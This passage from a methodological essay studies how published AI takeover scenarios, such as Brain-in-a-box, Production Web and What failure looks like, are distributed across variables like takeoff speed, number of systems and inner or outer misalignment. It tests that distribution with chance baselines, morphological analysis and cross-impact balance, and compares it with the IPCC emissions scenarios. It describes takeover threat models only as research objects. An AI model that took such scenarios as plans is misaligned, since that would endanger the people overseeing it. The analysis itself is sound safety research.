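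Kappa is misleading for variables that hardly vary. If one coder marks all 30 stories as agentic and the other marks 29, they agree on 97% of stories, but chance agreement is also 97%, so kappa is 0. Agency and generality hardly vary across takeover scenarios, so researchers should report the raw percentage agreement as well as kappa.

Small disagreements also add up across variables. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each variable, and their disagreements are independent across variables, they will put a story in the same cell 73% of the time with three variables (0.9³) and 39% of the time with nine (0.9⁹).

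Published classifications of the same scenario already differ. The earlier comparison of seven scenarios classed the second part of *What failure looks like* as inner misalignment. *Clarifying AI X-risk*, which builds on the 2022 literature review, puts the same story among those that combine specification gaming, where a system exploits flaws in its training objective, with goal misgeneralisation, where it learns a different goal. These correspond roughly to outer and inner misalignment, so the story counts as inner misalignment in the first classification and as both kinds in the second.

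The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* compares five views of how AI progress might speed up, using four yes-or-no questions. Three of the 20 answers are marked as uncertain with a question mark. As written, the five views give four different combinations of answers, but resolving the uncertain answers could leave as few as three or as many as five. According to a note beside Kokotajlo's row, it needs to be split because he has several scenarios in mind.

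### Eight entries in eight cells

The seven scenarios described earlier show how to compare a corpus with chance. They give eight entries, because *Brain-in-a-box* has an outer-misaligned version and an inner-misaligned one. The three main variables give eight cells.

| Speed and number of systems | Outer misalignment | Inner misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, one system | Brain-in-a-box | Brain-in-a-box |
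| Sudden, several systems | Flash economy | (none) |
| Incremental, one system | Soft takeoff, in either column | Soft takeoff, in either column |
| Incremental, several systems | What failure looks like, part 1; Another (outer) alignment failure story; Production Web | What failure looks like, part 2 |

The entries fill six cells if the coder puts *Soft takeoff* in one column, or seven if the coder enters it in both. If each of the eight entries landed in a random cell, a particular cell would stay empty with probability (7/8)⁸, or about 0.34, so on average the entries would fill 8 × (1 − 0.34), or about 5.25 cells. The real entries are spread slightly more evenly than random placement would produce. If *Soft takeoff* is entered twice, nine entries fill seven cells, compared with about 5.6 under random placement.

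If eight stories were placed at random, three or more would land in the same cell about half the time, so the cell with three stories could easily be due to chance. A set this small can reveal only extreme clustering. The number of occupied cells would be unusually low by the common 5% standard only if all eight stories fell into three cells or fewer, which happens by chance about 2% of the time.

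The lack of clustering also reflects how the comparison was made. It counted each plot once, however many people had retold it, and it used variables that distinguish these particular stories. If nine more publications had retold the outer-misaligned *Brain-in-a-box* and each had been counted, the 17 entries would fill six cells, compared with about 7.2 expected by chance, and more than half of the entries would be in one cell.

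Scenario planners deliberately choose varied scenarios. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a common method in which a workshop picks the two most uncertain factors and combines them into four themes. Writing one story per theme covers all four, whereas four stories assigned to themes at random would cover about 2.7 on average. We can't tell from such a set what its makers would have written without the instruction to vary, so scenarios from these sets should be labeled in the corpus.

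### Two ways to compare with chance

Spreading stories evenly over the cells is a crude baseline, because writers may prefer a value on one variable without preferring any particular combination. An alternative is to shuffle each variable's values among the stories, keeping the number of stories with each value fixed. If *Soft takeoff* counts as outer misalignment, five of the eight entries have incremental progress, five have several systems and six have outer misalignment. Shuffling would put an average of 8 × 5/8 × 5/8 × 6/8, or about 2.3 stories, in the cell that holds three. It would put about half a story in the empty cell, so that gap is not surprising.

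Each baseline detects a different kind of clustering. All eight entries involve agentic, general AI, so shuffling their attributes leaves them all agentic and general and cannot detect this strongest cluster. If each entry were equally likely to fall into any of the four combinations of agency and generality, the probability that all eight would share one would be 1 in 16,384. Writers therefore almost certainly didn't choose combinations at random, but they might have left out the other three because those seemed unlikely or because nobody thought of them.

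### Why a large scenario space is mostly empty

Using more variables creates the opposite problem. Nine two-valued variables give 512 cells. Fifty stories can fill at most 50 of them, so at least 462 stay empty however the stories are distributed. Stories scattered at random would fill about 48 and leave 464 empty. A finding that 90% of the scenario space is unexplored would therefore follow from the number of stories and cells, and would not be evidence about writers or plausibility.

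Some frameworks are far larger. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, a proposal for classifying the dangers of advanced AI, uses 13 dimensions that yield millions of combinations. Almost all of them would have no scenarios even if every researcher in the field wrote scenarios full time.

A scenario space can be this empty even when no people write the scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that generates conflict scenarios among six countries. The countries form 15 pairs, each at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible outcomes. The program allowed at most five events in each story and had rules about what can happen, and it reached only 8 of those outcomes. It does not favour familiar stories, but its limits still left more than 99.9% of the space empty.

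The more cells there are, the more stories are needed to interpret an empty one. If each story were equally likely to fall in any cell, independently of the others, it would take 23 stories to bring the chance that a particular cell stayed empty below 5% with 8 cells, 95 with 32 cells, and 1,533 with 512 cells. Writers borrow from one another, so more stories are needed in practice.

When there are far more cells than stories, most cells will be empty however the stories are distributed, so counting pairs of stories that share a cell is more informative than counting empty cells. Fifty stories make 1,225 pairs, and placing the stories at random in 512 cells would put about 2.4 of those pairs together on average. Ten stories in one cell would alone make 45 such pairs, which would be clear evidence of clustering.

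### Estimating how many cells are still unseen

Ecologists have a related problem when they count the species in a forest, since a short survey misses the rare ones. The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, uses the number of species seen exactly once (*f*₁) and exactly twice (*f*₂) to estimate how many there are in total:

estimated total = observed total + *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

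A survey that has seen many species only once has probably missed others, but few are likely to be left if nearly every species has turned up several times. For scenarios, each cell counts as a species and each story as a sighting.

Suppose a corpus has 30 stories in 12 cells. Six cells hold one story each, three hold two each, and the other three hold the remaining 18. The estimated total is 12 + 6² ÷ (2 × 3) = 18 cells, so about six more would probably fill if people kept writing as they do now. A related rule estimates the chance that the next story falls in a new cell by dividing the number of single-story cells by the number of stories, which here gives 6 ÷ 30, or 20%.

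Chao1 gives a low estimate of how many cells the present writers, with their present habits, would eventually reach. It does not identify those cells or measure how likely their scenarios are. The expected number of stories in a cell depends on plausibility multiplied by writing propensity, so a cell that authors never write about because it would reveal dangerous details adds nothing to *f*₁ or *f*₂, exactly as if its scenario were impossible. In a space of 32 cells, an estimate of 18 leaves 14 that the writers may never reach, for either reason.

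The estimate is also sensitive to mistakes. If a coder wrongly moves one story from a dense cell to an empty one, there are 13 filled cells, seven with a single story, and the estimate rises from 18 to about 21. If one of the cells with two stories actually holds a story and its retelling, the correct estimate is about 24.

This estimator fails badly on a set that someone selected for variety. In the eight-cell example, five cells hold one entry (*f*₁ = 5) and none holds two (*f*₂ = 0), so the usual formula would divide by zero. A corrected version adds *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) ÷ (2(*f*₂ + 1)) = 10 to the six occupied cells, which gives 16 cells when only eight exist.

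A better use of Chao1 is to compare groups of writers. If researchers apply it to English-language forum posts and writers in another language fill many cells beyond the estimate, the forum's writers probably left those cells out by habit. The comparison works best if the groups have had little contact.

### Changing the variables

Whether scenarios cluster also depends on which variables the coders use and how finely they divide them. The table below shows the same eight entries coded in five ways, with *Soft takeoff* in a single cell. "Shared pairs" is the number of pairs of entries that fall in the same cell.

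| Variables | Cells | Filled cells (by chance) | Shared pairs (by chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and number of systems | 4 | 4 (3.6) | 7 (7) |
| Speed, number of systems and misalignment | 8 | 6 (5.25) | 3 (3.5) |
| The same, with a stricter threshold for "sudden" | 8 | 5 (5.25) | 6 (3.5) |
| The same as the second row, with outer misalignment split into mild and severe | 12 | 7 (6.0) | 1 (2.3) |
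| The same as the second row, plus agency and generality | 32 | 6 (7.2) | 3 (0.9) |

The stricter threshold comes from the Centre for Future Generations, which defines a discontinuous take-off as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. *Flash economy* takes several months, so it would count as incremental progress under this definition. Four stories would then share one cell, and no story would combine sudden progress with several systems, so the choice of definition alone can make a region look neglected.

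Splitting outer misalignment into mild and severe cases has the opposite effect, because it breaks up the three-story cell. The training objectives in the first part of *What failure looks like* and in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* are fairly close to what people want, whereas the systems in *Production Web* simply maximise output. Adding agency and generality leaves the stories grouped as they were but creates empty cells around them, so the stories share cells more than three times as often as chance would predict.

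Compilers also differ on which variables matter. The Centre for Future Generations considered discontinuous take-off but left it out of its nine core parameters because it mostly affects the chance of misalignment. It then presented its scenarios with two key variables, one of which is whether automated AI research drives rapid growth in capabilities. The seven-scenario comparison has three main variables, including speed. Someone coding the finished set could use nine, three or two variables, and would get a different result each time.

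*Clarifying AI X-risk* shows a cluster that may depend on such choices. It sorts accounts of AI catastrophe by the source of misalignment and the path to disaster, and five of them fall in the cell that combines specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation with power-seeking AI. The paper puts its own research group's consensus view in the same cell and takes the overlap as a sign that several researchers agree on the basics. But the classification doesn't record speed, and adding it could separate some of the five. Globaia likewise treats the clustering on its map, where most futures involve giving up control, as a finding. It doesn't compare the clustering with a baseline, and the pattern depends on which 34 futures its makers included.

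Researchers can reduce this dependence by choosing several codings before they count and reporting which gaps appear in all of them. The combination of sudden progress with several inner-misaligned systems is empty in every version of the table that records misalignment. Every cell with narrow or non-agentic AI is also empty in the version that includes those variables. Eight entries are too few to establish that either gap is real, but both are worth a closer look.

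## Finding combinations that contradict themselves

If the assumptions that define an empty cell cannot all be true, nobody could write a credible story for it, and its emptiness needs no further explanation. A proven contradiction is therefore the strongest evidence for the plausibility explanation. The empty cells found so far are those that combine sudden progress with several inner-misaligned systems, and those where narrow or non-agentic AI takes over.

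### Judging assumptions in pairs

General morphological analysis lays out problems that have many parts and little numerical data. Its users choose the variables, list the values each can take, and treat every combination as a candidate scenario. The resulting scenario space is usually too large to read through, so they shrink it by cross-consistency assessment. Judges decide whether each pair of values from different variables could hold in the same scenario, and delete every combination that contains an inconsistent pair.

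There are far fewer pairs than cells. Four variables with four values each give 256 cells but only 96 pairs, and nine yes-or-no variables give 512 cells but only 144 pairs. When every variable has two values, judging one pair contradictory removes a quarter of the cells (128 of the 512), even if the judgment is mistaken.

The Centre for Future Generations used parts of morphological analysis to develop its scenarios, along with expert groups loosely modelled on the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds. Its team calls the result a record of how they combined these tools with their own judgment, and does not claim the method is universally replicable.

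The possible values of speed, number of systems and misalignment form 12 pairs, and ten of them raise no obvious objection. The other two, sudden progress with several systems and incremental progress with one, are strained but not contradictory, as *Flash economy* and *Soft takeoff* show. All eight cells survive, including the empty one, so contradiction does not explain why it is empty. A judge who rejected sudden progress with several systems would also have to reject *Flash economy*. Whenever a judgment rules out a published story, either the judgment or the story is wrong, and researchers should find out which.

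Judging assumptions in pairs can miss contradictions that arise only among three. For example, any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot: every dangerous system gives a warning, people shut down every system in time once it gives a warning, and a dangerous system takes over. Writing a short outline for each surviving cell can catch such cases.

### Logical, empirical and normative objections

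Judges can reject a pair for quite different reasons, and only some of those reasons make a takeover impossible.

| Objection | What the judge claims | Example | What to do with the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | The two values exclude each other by definition. | One system takes over, and the systems that take over fight one another. | Delete them. |
| Empirical | The two values could coexist, but the world does not work that way. | Sudden progress happens, and several systems take over. | Keep them and estimate how unlikely they are. |
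| Normative | The combination is unwelcome, unhelpful or outside the project's purpose. | Powerful open-weight models exist, and nobody misuses them on a large scale. | Keep them. |

The Centre for Future Generations left out one combination on normative grounds and rejected another, an AI arms race without automated AI research, on empirical grounds. British officials removed 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent, mixing empirical and logical objections, so some of the 19 may have been possible.

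A combination may contradict itself only because of how its terms are defined. If a takeover requires systems with goals, and "non-agentic" means having none, then non-agentic takeover is impossible. That would explain 16 of the 24 empty cells in the 32-cell space. But under Clarke and Martin's definition, a system can have goals without being agentic. They object to non-agentic takeover because such systems plan too poorly, which is an empirical claim. No definition rules out a takeover by narrow AI.

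Passing is only weak evidence that a cell is plausible. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges reject 20% of implausible cells and 5% of plausible ones. A cell then passes with probability 0.95 under the selection explanation and 0.80 under the plausibility explanation, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A rejection favours implausibility by 4 to 1, which raises a 50% probability of implausibility to 80%. Rejections are conclusive only if judges almost never reject plausible cells, which is realistic for logical objections but much less so for empirical ones.

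### Scoring how assumptions influence one another

Cross-impact balance replaces the yes-or-no question about each pair with a score. Judges rate from −3 to +3 how strongly each state (the method's word for a value) promotes or hinders every state of the other variables. They rate each direction separately, so speed can influence the number of systems but not the reverse.

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, set out the calculation in a study of Germany's energy transition, where a language model played the experts. For a scenario *z*, the score of state *l* of variable *j* is

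θ(*j*, *l*) = Σ *C*(*zᵢ* → *l*), summed over every variable *i* other than *j*

Here *zᵢ* is the state of variable *i* in the scenario, and *C*(*zᵢ* → *l*) is the judges' score for that state's influence on *l*. A scenario is consistent if, for every variable, no other state scores higher than the one in the scenario. Each assumption then has at least as much support from the others, taken together, as any alternative would.

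A small invented matrix for AI takeover illustrates how this works. Its three variables are speed (fast or slow progress, standing for sudden and incremental), the number of systems that take over (one or many), and the warnings people get beforehand (none or repeated). Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

| | One system | Many systems | No warnings | Repeated warnings |
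|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Slow | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| One system | | | +1 | −1 |
| Many systems | | | −1 | +1 |

The positive scores in the first row are based on the idea that fast progress leaves rivals no time to catch up and the public no time to notice. Nothing in the matrix affects speed, so fast and slow both score zero, and a scenario can never fail because of its speed.

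Whether a cell is consistent depends on the other two variables. In "fast, one, none", "one system" scores +2 and "many systems" scores −2. "No warnings" scores 2 + 1 = 3 and "repeated warnings" scores −3. Each chosen state has the highest score for its variable, so the cell is consistent. The table gives the same calculation for all eight cells.

| Cell | Score of one : many | Score of none : repeated | Result |
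|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, one, none | 2 : −2 | 3 : −3 | Consistent |
| Fast, one, repeated | 2 : −2 | 3 : −3 | Fails on warnings |
| Fast, many, none | 2 : −2 | 1 : −1 | Fails on systems |
| Fast, many, repeated | 2 : −2 | 1 : −1 | Fails on both |
| Slow, one, none | −1 : 1 | 0 : 0 | Fails on systems |
| Slow, one, repeated | −1 : 1 | 0 : 0 | Fails on systems |
| Slow, many, none | −1 : 1 | −2 : 2 | Fails on warnings |
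| Slow, many, repeated | −1 : 1 | −2 : 2 | Consistent |

The two remaining cells are "fast, one, none", which is close to *Brain-in-a-box*, and "slow, many, repeated", which resembles the gradual stories with several systems. If the stories turned out to cluster in those two cells, the matrix would seem to explain why.

### How one judgment changes the result

Now suppose the judges think fast progress slightly favours many systems, so they score its effect as −1 on one system and +1 on many systems. They could have good reasons. If progress jumps because someone finds a far more efficient way to use computers that many laboratories already own, several laboratories could make the jump at nearly the same time, and copies of the first system might leak.

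In the fast cells, "many systems" now scores +1 and "one system" scores −1. This makes "fast, many, none" consistent, since its warnings scores already favoured "none" by 1 to −1, and makes "fast, one, none" inconsistent. "Slow, many, repeated" remains consistent. That single change replaces the story that resembles *Brain-in-a-box* with the one that resembles *Flash economy*, so the more famous story now looks impossible. If the judges see no influence either way and enter zero for both, the two states tie and both fast stories are consistent, which makes three consistent combinations.

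Ross and Ross test such sensitivity by repeatedly adding random errors to the matrix and recording how often a scenario stays consistent. The standard deviation of the errors depends on the experts' confidence, from 0.2 for the most confident scores to 1.5 for the least. If every score in the small matrix had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.5, "fast, one, none" would stay consistent in about 95% of trials and "slow, many, repeated" in about 75%. "Fast, many, none" would be consistent in only about 2%.

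These figures suggest that the original result is robust, but they assume that the random errors should be centred on the judges' own scores. When the trials start from the second set of judgments instead, "fast, many, none" is consistent in about 62% of them. Random errors simulate small, scattered mistakes by the judges, but not a mistaken belief shared by the whole panel about whether fast progress favours one system, which is the mistake that matters most here.

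An inconsistent cell in cross-impact balance is also weaker evidence against a combination than a contradictory cell in cross-consistency assessment. A cell is inconsistent if any rival state scores even slightly higher, so a cell can be inconsistent without anyone believing that the combination is impossible.

The calculation does not measure probability either. Suppose, using invented numbers that fit the original matrix, that fast progress has a probability of 10%. It leads to one system 70% of the time, and no warnings follow in 80% of those cases. The consistent cell "fast, one, none" then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5.6%. If slow progress leads to one system 40% of the time, and repeated warnings follow in half of those cases, the inconsistent cell "slow, one, repeated" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 18%. The rejected takeover scenario is more than three times as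 likely as the accepted one because slow progress is much more likely than fast progress, and the matrix does not include that information.

Ross and Ross warn that a scenario can be consistent under cross-impact balance without forming a coherent narrative. A failure in cross-impact balance should therefore never by itself put a cell in the "contradictory" group. At most, it is a reason to ask experts how improbable the cell is.

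### A morphological study of AI futures

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies morphological analysis to the future of AI in general, including futures without a takeover. It uses 14 variables, each with three or four values, such as the speed of the transition to advanced AI, how widely the technology spreads, the race between countries and companies, the main technical danger and the strength of international governance. The paper gives the total number of values as 47, but its table of results lists 46, which produce the 15,116,544 combinations it reports.

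The researchers surveyed people at AI companies (including DeepMind and OpenAI), universities, risk organisations and government bodies, and also recruited through AI alignment forums and conferences on existential risk. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely each value was and 42 on how strongly it would affect society and security. Respondents found impact harder to judge. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, include these:

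| Value | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Slow transition | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Moderate transition, uncontrolled | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Moderate transition, competitive | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Fast transition (minutes to days) | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Decentralised: anyone can obtain the systems | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Multipolar: leading companies in several countries have them | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Centralised: one laboratory or government programme has them | 0.38 | 0.75 |

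The likelihoods of the four transitions add up to 1.88, so they cannot be probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes and are better read as a ranking. Respondents also rated candidates for the main technical danger, giving misaligned goals 0.74, influence-seeking 0.65 and inner misalignment 0.57.

Kilian and colleagues then combined the values in pairs by averaging their ratings. Their method includes a cross-consistency assessment, but their example of an inconsistent pair is a value paired with itself. They report 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones. Yet 46 values form only 981 pairs that join different variables, so they must have counted some pairs more than once or kept pairs that cross-consistency assessment normally excludes. It is unclear from the total how many pairs, if any, they rejected as contradictory.

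Averaging cannot detect contradictions, because respondents rated each value independently. For example, systems that anyone can obtain (0.49) fit awkwardly with monopolisation by a few technology companies (0.63), but the pair averages 0.56. Fast progress confined to one laboratory, a combination many writers find natural, scores only about 0.42. The researchers also calculated correlations between ratings, including a strong negative one between a fast transition and a wait of over 40 years for advanced AI. These correlations show which ratings move together, but not whether anyone judged that two values cannot both be true.

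*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes the study as an application of cross-impact analysis, the broader family of methods that includes cross-impact balance. But the respondents never scored how one value influences another, so their answers cannot be used in the balance calculation. More respondents would not solve this. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds, but ratings of single risks do not show which of the 276 possible pairs could occur together.

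### Four futures and the familiar stories

Kilian and colleagues turned the pairs into scenarios using k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points with similar numerical values into a number of groups set by the user. They chose four groups, then assigned values to them and wrote a future for each.

| Future | Transition | Who has advanced AI | Main danger | Arrival | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
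| Balancing Act | Slow | Spread widely | Misuse, especially cyberattacks | Over 40 years | Low to moderate impact, medium to low likelihood |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate, competitive | Large companies in several countries | Institutions cannot keep up | 20 to 40 years | One of the more plausible futures |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Unexpected | Networks of many interacting systems | Misaligned goals | 20 to 40 years | Between somewhat and very likely |
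| Emergence | Fast | One company or government programme | Power-seeking and inner misalignment | Under 20 years | Somewhat unlikely, very high impact |

*Emergence* closely resembles *Brain-in-a-box* with an arms race added. *Accelerating Change* and *Shadow Intelligent Networks* share the many actors and more gradual change of *What failure looks like* and *Production Web*, but the match is loose because neither future has to end in takeover. *Balancing Act* has no counterpart among the seven stories. Only *Emergence* has a fast transition, and it has a single centre of control, so none of the four futures has the combination missing from the seven stories, sudden progress with several inner-misaligned systems.

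This supports the plausibility explanation less than it seems to, even though a survey and an algorithm produced much the same gap as the writers did, because k-means grouped values by how similar their ratings were. The fast transition and centralised control were both rated high in impact and fairly low in likelihood, so they would tend to be grouped together whether or not one makes the other more likely. By the researchers' own averages, a fast transition with multipolar control is the more likely pair, at about 0.56. That pair is missing from the four futures because of how the researchers formed them, so its absence doesn't show that respondents judged it implausible.

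The ratings are more informative than the groups. The researchers rated the future closest to the best-known takeover story as the least likely, but gave its defining features some of the highest impact ratings. If writers chose stories by likelihood, the best-known one should have been rated more likely. People may instead retell it because its consequences would be so extreme, which would raise its writing propensity. Kilian and colleagues, however, conclude from the low ratings that researchers were starting to find flaws in the standard argument. If so, the story may have become famous when specialists found it more likely.

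These opinions also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released weeks after Kilian and colleagues posted their paper on 6 November 2022. Respondents rated advanced AI within 20 years at only 0.42.

### Listing the outcomes that events can reach

Cross-consistency assessment and cross-impact balance both examine a finished combination without checking whether any sequence of events leads to it. Polyscene, the program that reached 8 of 32,768 possible combinations of wars, does check this. Abdelwahed and colleagues (October 2026) give it a starting situation, a list of actions with the conditions for each, the goals of everyone involved, and a maximum number of events per story. It then finds one story for each outcome that the rules allow within that limit.

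The rules replace much of an expert's judgment of what is believable. Each action must serve its actor's goals, answer an action directed at that actor, or prepare for something that does. Later actions must connect to earlier events, and no actor may act from a situation that has already occurred in the story. Users can also list pairs of facts that may never be true at the same time. The program checks these pairs after every event, so it catches contradictions that develop partway through a story. It accepts incompatible facts only in pairs, which its makers acknowledge as a limit of the implementation.

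Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate the rules with a simplified version of a 1972 exercise by the oil company Shell. Two questions define four outcomes: whether the oil producers' cartel stays united, and whether war breaks out in its region. Limited to three events, the program finds two of these outcomes. In one, war breaks out, an importing country resupplies its ally and the united cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits during peacetime and the importer's economy grows.

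Neither of the two missing outcomes is contradictory, though a reader who saw only the two finished stories might think so. A divided cartel in a region at war needs four events, so it appears once the limit rises from three events to four. The program deliberately excludes a united cartel at peace because Shell already expected that outcome, and good scenarios should challenge expectations.

The main study covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, which form 15 pairs. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021, the program reached 5 outcomes with four events, 8 with five, 9 with six and 11 with seven. With a limit of five events, five of the 15 pairs went to war in its stories. Abdelwahed and colleagues then compared these stories with what had happened by 1 January 2026. Three wars had broken out among the six countries, and each appeared at the end of at least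 one story.

Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three wars. But random choice is a weak baseline, since anyone following the news in 2021 could have named several hostile pairs. The developers also chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened, although they limited the starting data to 2020 and earlier. They counted a war as covered if it appeared in any story, which is easier than producing one story with the right result for all 15 pairs. They present the comparison as an illustration, not as a standalone test.

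The program's clearest miss came from a second study, on shipping. For the Suez Canal, it found only that the route could close, ships could divert, or both could happen. These outcomes cover the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the stops in factory production that followed in January 2024. Raising the limit from five events to seven added no outcomes, so the limit was not the cause. Something in the rules or the starting data excluded a result that later occurred. The same kind of error could leave a cell empty in a takeover study, where there would be no real event to reveal it.

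A similar program for AI takeover would have the advantage over judging pairs that it could discover an unexpected route to a strained combination. *Soft takeoff* shows such a route from incremental progress to one system in control. But someone would have to list the possible actions, and no story could include an event that is not on the list. For the six countries, Abdelwahed and colleagues had a ready-made classification of how states interact, drawn from news reports. For shipping, they took the actions from research on supply chains. AI takeover has no record of past cases, so its actions would most likely come from published takeover stories and bring the clusters in those stories with them.

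### Judges who have read the stories

Human judges raise the same problem. A specialist who scores fast progress at +2 for one system may have worked through how quickly laboratories can copy one another, or may be remembering *Brain-in-a-box*. If the score comes from memory, the familiar cells will come out as consistent whether or not the neglected takeovers are likely, and the matrix's agreement with the corpus will be almost useless as evidence.

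Kilian and colleagues' respondents probably included many readers of those stories. A call for participants in an early version of the survey, *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk request for participation*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people regularly post and discuss takeover scenarios. In the final survey, ratings varied widely among people with basic knowledge of AI safety, while those with more experience agreed more closely. Kilian and colleagues think experience leads to more moderate and nuanced judgment. But experienced people have also read the same stories as their colleagues, which would make their ratings converge too.

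Group discussion can add to the convergence. Ross and Ross note that a panel's consensus may reflect its majority or a few dominant members, and that panels rarely record dissent. Koessler and Schuett list anonymous, remote participation among the advantages of cross-impact analysis. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree in the room, but it doesn't remove the influence of shared reading, which also affects Ross and Ross's simulated experts.

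Researchers can make the judgments less dependent on takeover stories by asking judges for reasons. A judge who rejects a pair or scores it strongly would write down the mechanism behind that judgment, for example that copying a rival's system takes months. A second person with no stake in the result would then try to describe a case in which the mechanism fails. A rejection that survives this test is better supported than one backed only by a score, and a computer security specialist can check a claim about copying without having read any takeover stories.

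It would also help to have two panels score the pairs, one of AI risk specialists and one of people who know the relevant mechanisms but not the scenario literature, such as economists who study how technologies spread. If both panels reject the same pair for the same reason, shared reading is an unlikely cause. If only the specialists give fast progress +2 for one system, researchers should run the calculation with each panel's scores and report every cell whose result changes. In the small matrix, those cells would be "fast, one, none" and "fast, many, none", and neither panel's scores would be enough to call either story impossible.

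## How the same test came out for climate emissions scenarios

Climate researchers have run this kind of test on a finished set of scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The scenarios describe how much greenhouse gas people might emit up to 2100. Climate modellers use these figures to project temperature and rainfall, so any future the scenario writers leave out is also missing from the projections.

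### Forty scenarios from four storylines

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) contains 40 scenarios, all derived from four short accounts of the coming century, called storylines. Each storyline assumes that the world either globalises or divides into regions, and that people put either economic growth or the environment first. In its next general assessment, the IPCC conceded that this two-way division was an oversimplification.

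| Storyline | World economy | Priority | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Globalised | Economic growth | Incomes in rich and poor countries largely converge, and energy use grows fast. |
| A2 | Regional | Economic growth | Population grows fast, the economy grows slowly, and countries rely on cheap fossil fuels. |
| B1 | Globalised | Environment | Population growth is low, the economy grows fast, and countries move away from fossil fuels. |
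| B2 | Regional | Environment | Population grows more slowly than in A2, and economic growth is intermediate. |

Modelling teams then turned the storylines into numbers. In one A1 scenario described by the IPCC, average energy use per person rises from 54 gigajoules in 1990 to 115 in 2050, while the carbon released per terajoule falls from 21 tonnes to 16. Emissions per person therefore rise by about 60%. Other A1 scenarios have the same rich, globalised world but different energy supplies. A1T relies on non-fossil energy, A1FI relies heavily on fossil fuels, and A1B uses a balance of the two.

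The IPCC left some futures out of its emissions scenarios on purpose. The terms of reference ruled out explicit climate policies. The IPCC also excluded large-scale environmental or economic collapse, though it acknowledged that such catastrophes feature prominently in the literature, and it declined to name a best guess or assign probabilities. The empty collapse cells are therefore not evidence about how likely a collapse is.

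Other gaps came from the way the group worked. *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research* (Lloyd and Schweizer, 2013) traces the storylines to a method called Intuitive Logics, in which experts meet, agree on the two most important uncertainties and write a story for each of the four combinations. The IPCC group then set everything else to fit each story: population, economic growth, energy use per unit of output, carbon per unit of energy, fossil fuel supplies and land use. If these six variables had only two possible values each, they could combine in 64 ways, and four storylines can describe at most four of them. The method has no step for considering the other 60.

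Lloyd and Schweizer expect such groups to miss plausible futures because people overrate the likelihood of what is familiar and are too sure of their estimates. Lloyd and Schweizer cite a review of ten studies in which participants gave ranges that they were 98% confident contained the right answer. In the median study, the answer fell outside the range 30% of the time. Discussion does not reliably correct these errors, because group members defer to senior or forceful colleagues and keep contrary evidence to themselves.

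### Scoring the storylines

Vanessa Schweizer tested the storylines in her doctoral research, finished in 2010, and then in a published study with Elmar Kriegler. They used cross-impact balance, which scores how assumptions influence one another and can also grade inconsistent scenarios. For each variable, the method compares the support for the state the scenario assumes with the support for the best-supported state. The largest gap is the scenario's inconsistency score, so a perfectly consistent scenario scores 0. Lloyd and Schweizer give the example of a world with low population, high incomes and little education. On the variable with the largest gap, the best-supported state scores 13 and the assumed state scores −20, so the inconsistency score is 33.

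Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored every possible combination of their variables' states, including those the IPCC had never described. They found that the four storylines varied widely in consistency and that the IPCC set underrepresented one type of highly carbon-intensive development.

In the earlier version of the study, described in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer found that highly carbon-intensive futures were perfectly consistent, including some with emissions that might exceed anything in the IPCC report. This result held up well when she changed the underlying judgments. The consistency of the A1T scenarios, which have the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, depended much more on those judgments and increased substantially when she strengthened the influence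 of global environmental policy on the energy system.

One would expect the opposite if the writers had simply kept the combinations that fit together best. They included storylines with weak internal support and gave little room to a type of future with strong support. But as with the small takeover matrix, a low inconsistency score does not make a future probable. Schweizer also interprets inconsistent scenarios as unstable or transitional rather than impossible. If the judgments behind the scores are sound, the scores rule out one explanation of the gap, that carbon-intensive futures are internally inconsistent. The IPCC writers may still have had other good reasons to think such futures unlikely.

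### What the review archive shows

Bastien Girod studied how people chose the same scenarios. The IPCC published one baseline scenario, which describes emissions without climate policy, in 1990, but six in 1992 and six again in 2000. In *Why six baseline scenarios*, a thesis at ETH Zurich, Girod (2006) examined whether science explained the increase.

He interviewed scenario experts, including several of the report's writers, and went through the open archive of comments that governments and expert reviewers had made on the drafts. He also compared the results with 75 baseline scenarios from other sources and with eight sets of global storylines. He found outside influence at several points:

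- Without the final plenary, the meeting where governments approve the text, the report would have recommended four scenarios as the smallest adequate set, one for each storyline. It recommended six.
- The writers had two fossil-heavy versions of A1, one based on coal (A1C) and one on oil and gas (A1G). The summary for policymakers merges them into A1FI.
- The writers gave the scenarios codes instead of names, mainly because they feared that the plenary would not agree on names. Had they called B1 "sustainability", Girod argues, users would have seen that it was hardly a world without intervention.
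- For the 1992 scenarios, the first draft had proposed a central scenario. The writers added further baselines only after governments asked for them.

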